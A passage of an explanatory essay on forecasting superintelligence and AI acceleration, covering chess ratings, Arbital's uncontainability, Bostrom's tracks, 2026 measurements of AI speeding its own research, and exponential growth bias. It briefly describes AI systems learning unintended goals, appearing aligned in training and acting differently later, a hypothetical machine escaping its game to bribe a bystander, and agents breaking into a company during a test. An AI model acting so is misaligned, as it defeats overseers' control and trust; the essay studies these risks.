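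The formula predicts results well when the rating gap is large. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) examined 1.54 million games rated by FIDE, the international chess federation. Players with leads of 700 to 900 points typically scored between 98 and 100 per cent. At smaller gaps, favourites did slightly worse than the formula predicts, scoring about 76 per cent instead of 80 with a 240-point lead, for example. Sonas proposed counting only five-sixths of any rating difference, which would lower the forecast for an 800-point lead to about 98 per cent.

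Ratings are less reliable for comparing players from separate groups. Berg found that human underdogs did better than the formula predicts, while underdogs in games between engines did worse. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 on a list of computer players in April 2026. The highest FIDE rating of Magnus Carlsen, the long-time world number one, is 2882. For that 770-point difference, the formula gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99 per cent. Stockfish would certainly be the favourite, but the engines on that list earned their ratings by playing one another, so the 99 per cent doesn't measure how it would do against Carlsen.

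### What the forecast depends on

The amateur's forecast works because she knows that the grandmaster wants to win, that nothing off the board affects the result, and that their ratings come from a long record of games. The forecast can fail badly if any of these conditions doesn't hold.

A chess grandmaster playing her six-year-old son may want to lose. If she does, her skill makes her loss almost certain, although a forecast based on ratings would strongly favor her. More generally, the more capable an agent is, the more a mistake about its goal matters, because the agent is more likely to get what it wants.

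Observers who don't know an agent's goal can still predict some of its behavior. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital about finding a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they were an efficient way to carry electricity, without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy, materials and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will probably try to secure them. From this we can predict little about what it would do once it had them.

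Nobody can rate a player who has never played, and nobody has a record of superintelligences running economies. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another, since Stockfish excels at chess but can't drive a car. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that Deep Blue's programmers had a basis for prediction other than its record. They knew how the program searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win.

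Anyone approving a machine smarter than themselves would need an argument based on its design, because they couldn't check its future actions one by one. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on a version of this problem, in which a self-improving agent has to reason about its own more intelligent successors. The chess computer Deep Blue was an easier case because people wrote its search procedure and set its objective directly. Developers of today's neural networks shape behaviour through training and can't simply read a system's goals from its code.

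The remaining condition is a bounded domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* concerns agents whose options people cannot fully anticipate. In theory, tic-tac-toe is simple enough to avoid this difficulty. Even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But a machine playing tic-tac-toe is also part of the real world. In Arbital's example, it uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but the forecast of a draw assumes that only moves on the board matter.

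In the strong form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Arbital gives the example of showing someone in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. That person could understand cooling a house with river water but wouldn't know the facts needed to see why the machine would work.

People who expect strong uncontainability often argue from history. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although they were the same species, so we shouldn't assume that we are the first generation to know all the rules that matter. This warning is reasonable, particularly for complicated and poorly understood subjects such as human psychology, but it has less force where the rules are well tested. For example, Yampolskiy quotes the claim that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary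 chemical reagents.

A richer domain usually gives an agent more ways to reach its goal, so it doesn't necessarily make success less likely. But people lose the ability to predict what else will happen along the way. A chess player who expects to lose has no reason to care which lost position she ends up in. But if a city asked a machine to end traffic deaths, residents would care a great deal whether it redesigned the junctions or stopped everyone from travelling. Both would achieve the goal, so residents could correctly predict that the machine would succeed without knowing which it would do.

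### Bostrom's tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom argued that people might predict the world after a singularity from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence. The superintelligence's technology would give it great power to make the world conform to its values, and its creators should be able to influence those values. Bostrom therefore proposed listing the few values that influential people would plausibly hold at the time. Each would correspond to an end state containing as much as possible of what is valued. He called this the track hypothesis because events, once on a track towards one of these end states, would inexorably reach it.

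This is the airport argument on a much larger scale. It requires knowing the machine's goal and its ability to achieve it, but not its methods. Even so, Bostrom recognised that people might know which value had won and still be unable to work out what physical arrangement would maximise it.

The weak point is the assumption that the machine would have the values its creators intended. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might have unintended values, but said this would require a serious mistake. More recent work suggests such mistakes could be fairly ordinary. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how training can produce goals that conflict with human intentions even when the developers mean well. A system may satisfy the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose, or learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. It could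 also appear to share its developers' aims during training and act on different ones only once it was capable enough.

Grey and Segerie report early examples of misalignment in current systems. These examples undermine the forecast, though they don't prove that future developers will fail to instil the right values. If training can produce goals that nobody intended, a list of what influential people value may leave out the course the world actually takes. Even a sincere statement of a developer's values would then be weak evidence about the end state.

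The hypothesis also holds only if one value, or a stable compromise, prevails. Influential people disagree about values, and many hold several that they have never ranked. "Human flourishing" could describe a quiet world of villages or a galaxy full of cities. The hypothesis is more useful as a conditional forecast that if a very powerful system reliably pursued a clearly specified value, the world would probably move towards it. That gives people a reason to argue about values beforehand and to ask how anyone would check which values a system had.

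Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Many possible values would lead it to do this, since most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. Not all would, because an agent might value leaving other planets alone.

### Competing agents

Bostrom expected economics to predict some of the behaviour of independent superintelligences if several competed, but he doubted whether there would be several.

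For example, suppose many machines bought electricity and its price doubled. Those that could easily use less would do so, and those that wasted it would fall behind. An economist could predict the direction of the change without understanding what the machines were computing. The forecast might be more reliable than a similar one about people, who often forget to compare prices.

But this assumes that the machines remain separate, want things that are scarce, and have to pay for them. In the same 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky asked whether a world of superintelligences would have conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one distinguishable agent. Two competitors might stop competing if they could merge, and the price of electricity would no longer limit a machine that could take over the power station.

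Even where the assumptions hold, economic reasoning often leaves several stable outcomes possible. Drivers all have good reason to keep to the same side of the road, but we can't infer from this whether it will be the left or the right. Competing superintelligences might similarly settle into any of several systems of property or government, and we couldn't predict which one just from knowing that each superintelligence was rational.

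### Nielsen's limits

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also took part in the 1998 symposium, thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He considered a future partly predictable if we have grounds for giving some possibilities more weight than others. A forecaster can therefore make progress by ruling out possibilities, even without knowing what will happen.

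Nielsen looked first to physics for limits on what a superintelligence could do. Under special relativity, faster-than-light signals would make it possible to send messages into the past, which is one reason to think that even a superintelligence couldn't send such signals. He also noted that in 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may be able to discover more limits on future technology by reasoning from what they already know.

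His other source was computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. One problem, Succinct Circuit Value, is to find the output of a potentially enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen overstated the result by writing that the proof also covers quantum computers. Most experts would expect quantum computers to have the same limit, but nobody has proved it.

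These limits are probably the firmest knowledge anyone has about a world after a singularity, but they often constrain less than they appear to. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess, extended to boards of any size, is also too hard to solve efficiently in every case. Chess engines still easily beat every human player, because they only need to find better moves than their opponents. A superintelligence likewise wouldn't need perfect solutions to outdo people at designing drugs or winning elections.

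Physical limits constrain institutions in some ways. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so no government on Earth could make split-second decisions there. But we can't infer from this delay whether the people or machines on Mars would obey that government. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and noted that such forecasts are already hard for our own society.

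### Which forecasts remain informative

Forecasts are still informative on several kinds of question:

- Who will win a contest with fixed rules, if the competitors' aims are clear and they have a record against each other or against similar opponents.
- Whether a proposed technology is possible at all, where it would violate a well-tested physical law or a mathematical proof.
- What capable agents are likely to seek whatever their final goals, such as energy, materials and a way to keep running.
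- How competing agents will respond to a change in price or scarcity, as long as they remain separate and cannot simply take what they want.
- Where a powerful system will steer events if it has a particular goal, provided that the goal is specific enough to distinguish between outcomes people care about.

They are much less informative on others:

- Which exact steps a more capable agent will take in a complicated domain, especially where the best step isn't obvious.
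- What side effects those steps will have on things that its goal leaves out.
- Which end state a superintelligence will bring about, if the only evidence of its goals is what its developers say they intended.
- Whether a set of barriers will hold such an agent, if the case for them depends on people having thought of every way out.
- Which laws, governments and forms of ownership will exist afterwards, since a great many are compatible with the same physics and with rational behaviour.
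- How likely an outcome is that nobody has yet conceived of.

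## When technical change outruns human decision-making

A forecast is useful only to people who have time to act on it. Suppose a government learned, correctly, that anyone would be able to buy a dangerous new weapon within eight months. Ministers would understand the problem, but they might still fail to negotiate a treaty, pass a law and train inspectors in time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI is likely to put societies in this position repeatedly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while the people who must respond think and meet at about their usual speed.

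### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort, which depends on the number of researchers and their productivity, grows by about 4 per cent a year. For AI, they combined two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI workers each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard this as an underestimate because the models also get better.

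While AI does only a tiny share of research, even a 25-fold increase in a year adds little to the total. The same growth matters much more once AI does as much research as humans, which they thought likely within two decades. If growth continued at that rate, humans and AI together would be doing about 13 times as much research a year later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing about 600 times faster than human effort. They get this figure by comparing annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. At those rates, AI effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80. Their conclusion doesn't depend on which ratio is used.

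Progress won't rise in proportion to effort, because researchers find the easier discoveries first and those working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century's progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years. A rough check gives about 500-fold. Effort growing at 4 per cent a year rises about fiftyfold in a century, and doing that century's work in a tenth of the time takes roughly ten times as much effort.

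"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" includes a conservative scenario in which training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Once AI research effort matches the human total, it still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. The paper also raises the growth needed for a century of technological progress in a decade from 600-fold to 10,000-fold, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The projected growth is still about a thousand times that requirement, and the paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not unless people agree to slow down.

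The margin is large, but it depends on fivefold annual growth continuing for years. If growth stopped after three years, AI effort would have risen only 125-fold. Reaching 10,000-fold would take nearly six years.

### Why uneven speed harms decisions

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and astronauts reach the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts about 31 hours instead of thirteen days.

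John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on the morning of 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on the evening of the 22nd. On the first day most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike, and they debated for much of the following week before settling on something less dangerous. If events had moved ten times faster, they would have had about 15 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

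If everything ran ten times faster, though, including the advisers' brains and the Soviet ships, nobody would notice a difference. The crisis becomes more dangerous only if events speed up relative to the people handling it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. In that time a minister would have to read the briefings, question the experts and hear objections.

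Institutions have the same difficulty. A parliament elected for five years would sit through fifty years' worth of technical change. If it could settle ten major questions about technology a year and eighty came up, its backlog would grow by seventy a year, even if its members could understand every question.

Faster research shortens the gaps between inventions, so more crises might occur in a year and several might overlap, but each could last as long as before. The Cuban missile crisis is a slightly misleading example, because faster research wouldn't have made Soviet freighters cross the Atlantic any sooner. An individual crisis gets shorter only when the things involved in it act faster, as when software attacks a computer network.

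AI will speed up some technologies more than others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help to design both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person. In computer security, attackers and defenders might both work at the speed of AI, so defenders would have a better chance of keeping up. Decision-makers would have the most trouble where AI speeds up the threat but the remedy still depends on factories, clinics or legislatures.

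### Forty months of lawmaking

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, on 1 August 2024. Many of its duties began to apply even later. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the Act was being negotiated, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered.

Things that grow at different rates can end up very far apart in a period of that length:

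| Quantity | Rate of growth | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | 4 per cent a year | 1.14-fold |
| Anything that doubles every 7 months | 3.3-fold a year | 52-fold |
| Computing power in notable frontier training runs, at the trend MacAskill and Moorhouse report | 4.5-fold a year | 150-fold |
| Anything that doubles every 4 months | 8-fold a year | about 1,000-fold |

The doubling times of 7 and 4 months refer to the time horizon, a measure that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, uses to track AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 two forecasters at the AI Futures Project had settled on 4 and 4.5 months. Starting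 from ten minutes, 52-fold growth would bring the horizon to almost nine hours, and thousandfold growth to about a month of full-time work.

It doesn't follow that AI would matter a thousand times as much. A task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained, with clear criteria for success, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and wait for a colleague to reply. And a firm that needs the right answer 99 times out of 100 may get little benefit from a model that succeeds half the time.

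The test measure can also understate the consequences of a small improvement. A model that helps with nine of the ten steps in making a dangerous pathogen is of limited use to someone who can't do the tenth. A model with a slightly longer horizon might help with that step too.

The figures in the table are a better guide to how quickly a law's technical details will go out of date than to how much society will change. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. If the largest training runs grow 150-fold in another 40 months, a threshold that once covered a few models could cover a great many. The drafters anticipated this and allowed the Commission to change the number without a new Act. A duty to report serious accidents would go out of date much more slowly because it doesn't depend on a numerical threshold.

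Legislatures can act much faster than the EU did. On 9 March 1933 the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day, and Franklin Roosevelt signed it that evening. Most members of the House hadn't seen a printed copy. The Act seems to have helped end the banking panic, but Congress acted that fast by skipping almost all deliberation.

### Why the change may be slower

In the 1998 symposium, Max More predicted a surge rather than a singularity, because superintelligent machines would still have to work through companies, governments and customers that move at a human pace. Hanson, like Thorstad later, doubted that runaway growth would happen, since people tend to make the easiest and most valuable improvements first, leaving harder and less valuable ones for later.

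Researchers now express Hanson's worry as a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Roughly, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount it does grows in line with its efficiency. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency then takes this many times as long as the one before:

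2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the last, so the eleventh takes a tenth as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and the eleventh takes nearly six times as long as the first. Values of r above 1 correspond to values of φ above 1 in Sandberg's equation, where the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

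Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would take five weeks. The estimates rest on limited historical data, and MacAskill and Moorhouse gave only about even odds that such a feedback loop would produce accelerating progress.

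Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth that reaches infinity at a particular date is also harder to produce than recent economic models imply. He describes growth that is faster than exponential but always finite, and he stresses the time needed to get from one generation of AI to the next. If training a new model always took three months, there could be only four generations a year, however clever the models were. Developers can partly avoid this delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, though nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

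Computing power may be a tighter limit. AI researchers need experiments to learn what works, and extra researchers help little if they have to queue for the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But experiments may not have to grow that much, because researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data from AI companies.

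Outside computing, physical processes limit the speed of much research. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over five years takes at least five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but argue that, averaged across all fields, rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. They add that AI researchers could design far better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations.

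The reply about averages supports the forecast of a century of progress in a decade, but it weakens the connection between that forecast and hard public decisions. One new weapon could force more of these decisions than a hundred years of mathematics. To judge how much pressure governments will be under, we would need to know which fields speed up.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that institutions will slow AI's effects. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from adopting those products and reorganising work around them, which takes years. Factories gained little from electricity when owners merely replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread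 at a similar pace, and more slowly still where mistakes can kill people. They therefore expect societies to have time to learn from experience, much as they did with earlier technologies.

This argument is persuasive about hospitals and law firms but less so about AI companies, where the people building a new model can start using it the same day. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work: it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, the companies have excellent data on their own work, and whoever automates it first gains an advantage over competitors. Some harms also don't require anyone outside the company that built the AI to adopt it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

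Slow adoption and fast research could easily occur together. The public would then have years to adjust to AI at work, while a few companies made decisions about much more capable systems that most people had never used.

### Measurements from 2026

AI progress sped up before there was much sign of AI improving itself. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that technique, so this acceleration is poor evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

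A new technique may also give only a temporary boost. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

METR can no longer easily check that prediction with its own measure. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few long tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to pace progress. Perplexity isn't limited by a shortage of hard tasks in the same way, but it is even further from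 anything the public would notice.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of its research that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This doesn't mean that research sped up by as much. Suppose that this 26 per cent had taken up 26 per cent of the company's research time and that AI now did it instantly. The other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so research overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people still lead, which would raise the figure.

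Anthropic's own estimates of the overall speed-up were below twofold that autumn. It estimated at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Chan and colleagues cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, for the view that productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

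METR, an outside group, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company before publishing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models.

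The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. If the new pace held, the 40 months a law might take would bring about as much progress as 76 months used to. That is still far from a century of progress in a decade, which would require technology as a whole to advance ten times as fast.

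Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered with little effort and partly because speeding up each employee doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. A programmer who finishes the code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment to run.

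METR's estimate is fairly fragile. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

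METR has had trouble measuring the effect of AI on ordinary programmers too. An earlier trial found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down. In a follow-up, newer tools seemed to speed them up, but some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the data showed and that the method had become unreliable.

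The November assessment found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. METR had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Readers can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but the redactions mean that the public has to take much on trust from a company with a large financial interest in the subject and a non-profit that needs that company's permission to look.

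Some forecasters still moved their estimates much earlier. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is himself concerned about AI, put the chance for 2027 somewhat below half and worried that others were overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even in that community, most people expected the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

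A three-year shift, prompted largely by one report, suggests that these dates are fairly uncertain. They could move back just as quickly if the next measurements show slower progress than expected. But slow lawmaking is a problem even for a legislature that doubts the 2027 date. If it began work in November 2026 on a law that took as long as the AI Act, the law would enter into force in about March 2030. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare emergency plans and powers in advance, activate them as evidence arrives, and require companies to report how much of their research AI is doing.

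## How people and forecasters judge very large and accelerating change

A legislature that starts early still has to judge how large the coming change will be, and its voters have to find that judgement believable. Nobody can run an experiment on a singularity, but psychologists have studied how people judge other very large or accelerating quantities, in pollution, savings, epidemics and bird deaths. People make large errors with all of them. Some of these errors shrink or disappear when researchers ask the question differently, so those errors are poor evidence of a limit on what people can comprehend.

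### Growth that keeps multiplying

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before. If the series continued, the index would reach about 22,000 five years later. When they asked for an intuitive estimate of that figure, 90 per cent of participants gave less than half of it.

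Psychologists now call this exponential growth bias, the tendency to judge growth that multiplies as if it added a similar amount each time. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the error with a simple formula. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extrapolate as if the yearly factor were:

α·e^(βb)

When shown numbers, most people took in only about a fifth of the exponent (β ≈ 0.2). In the pollution series b is 1, so the true yearly growth factor is 2.72. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people use a factor of 1.22, and 148 grows to only about 400 in five years. With graphs instead of numbers, β fell to about 0.04, which would give about 180. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that longer series didn't help either.

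A low guess about pollution may be reasonable, because few real indices nearly triple every year for a decade and people might expect a government to step in. McKenzie and Liersch avoided this ambiguity in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* by stating the growth rate. They asked 99 students at the University of California San Diego how much money someone would have after saving $400 a month for 40 years at 10 per cent interest. The median answer was less than a tenth of the correct amount, about $2.2 million too low.

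Half the students had a calculator, but it made almost no difference to their answers. Most of them added up the deposits, which come to $192,000, and then added 10 per cent once. Yet all the students with calculators believed they would have done worse without them. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, likewise found that people overestimate how well they can answer such questions, even with a spreadsheet. They point out that people who don't know they are making an error have little reason to look for help.

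The error may cost households money. American surveys in the 1970s and 1980s asked people how much in total they would expect to repay on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20 per cent, but the correct rate is about 35 per cent, because the borrower owes less every month. McKenzie and Liersch report that 98 per cent of respondents gave a rate that was too low. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used such data to show that more biased households borrow more and save less, even after allowing for many other differences.

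McKenzie and Liersch doubt that the instalment question quite measures failure to appreciate compounding, because forgetting that a debt shrinks is a different mistake. Their own experiment is better evidence for the bias, but it can't show how the bias affects people's finances.

### What corrected the error

COVID-19 let researchers study how people judge exponential growth while it is happening. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, conducted in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

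In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine a constant pace and stating that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than those of the other half, as the real numbers had. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the total about two weeks ahead. One group answered straight away, while the other first made four intermediate guesses, for dates three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173 per cent higher. In both studies, the people who got help also supported social distancing more, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker than for the change in the estimates.

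An even smaller change worked in Switzerland. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told 459 students from outside science and engineering about a country with 974 infections. Cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, and would reach about a million in 30 days. Handwashing and distancing would cut the growth to 9 per cent a day and the 30-day total to about 13,000.

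Students who read these growth rates and estimated how many infections the measures would prevent gave a median answer of 8,600, when the correct figure was about 985,000. Others read the same facts as doubling times of three and eight days, and their median answer was 82,000. In a third version, also with doubling times, students estimated how much time the country would gain before it reached a million cases. Their median answer was 50 days, which is correct. More than a third of them still guessed too low, compared with almost nine in ten of those who estimated the number of cases avoided.

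The type of question also affected how many students gave answers that were too low. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) compares the students' answers to three questions about cases, all with growth stated as a daily rate. When asked for the number of infections, 65 per cent underestimated it at the slower rate and 90 per cent at the faster rate. When asked how much difference the measures would make, 94 per cent gave too low an answer. Voters mostly face this last kind of question, because they have to compare a future with a policy to a future without it.

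Timmers and Wagenaar had found another remedy decades earlier, which was to invert the quantity. They suggested, for example, giving the shrinking area of land per person instead of a country's rising population. When they showed students falling series of numbers, the best quarter predicted correctly and most of the rest improved. The improvement with graphs was smaller. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found less bias among people who knew more mathematics, and when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. For savings, people can use the Rule of 72, which estimates the years money takes to double by dividing 72 by the yearly percentage interest. At 9 per cent, money doubles in about eight years, so $1,000 becomes about $8,000 in 24 years. McKenzie and Liersch describe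 a study in which people who learned the rule made smaller errors.

These remedies all rely on abilities people already have. Participants in the Swiss experiment learned no new concept between the version with a median of 8,600 and the version with a median of 50 days, so the first answer can't have shown that they were unable to understand exponential growth. For public deliberation about AI, the practical advice is to state how long something takes to double and how much time a proposed rule would gain. Warning people about the bias may not be enough, because Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about it still drastically underestimated the growth.

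People can calculate exponential growth correctly and still make a wrong forecast, because the growth rate may change. A participant in Lammers's third study who worked out that cases doubling every three days multiply 32-fold in 15 days would have answered correctly. But recorded American cases rose only a little over threefold between 31 March and 15 April, from about 190,000 to about 640,000, partly because so many people stayed at home.

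Growth can also accelerate so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In the example of Sandberg's equation that reaches infinity at year 20, knowledge is twenty times its initial level by year 19, but someone who expected every doubling to take as long as the first would predict a little under four times. The experiments above all used steady or nearly steady growth rates, so they provide little evidence about how people would judge such growth or whether the same remedies would work.

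### Two thousand birds and two hundred thousand

We can check whether a guess about case numbers is close, but it is harder to say what a person ought to feel about a number or how much they ought to pay for what it represents.

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues told shoppers in Atlanta about migrating birds that landed on ponds of waste oil and died. They asked each shopper how much their household would pay to cover the ponds with nets. Some read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists and economists call this insensitivity to scope, meaning that people's valuations hardly respond to how much is at stake.

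The study has several weaknesses. It was part of research that Exxon paid for after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when the company had a strong interest in showing that such surveys couldn't measure environmental damage. The shoppers were also told that the share of the bird population at risk ranged from "much less than 1%" to about 2%, so anyone who cared mainly about the survival of the species had little reason to pay more to save more birds. And nobody should expect payments to rise in proportion to the number of birds, because a shopper who offered $80 for 2,000 would then have to offer $8,000 for 200,000.

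In 1997 the economist Richard Carson listed more than thirty later surveys in which people offered significantly more for a larger benefit. Their offers usually rose much less than proportionally, so the bird study is probably an extreme case of a real pattern.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Concern, he says, rises steeply with the first victim or two and then levels off, so that 88 deaths feel no worse than 87. He calls this psychic numbing. In an experiment he ran with David Fetherstonhaugh and other colleagues, students rated a plan to save 4,500 refugees from disease as more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. The students seem to have responded to the share of the camp that would be saved, since the number of lives was the same.

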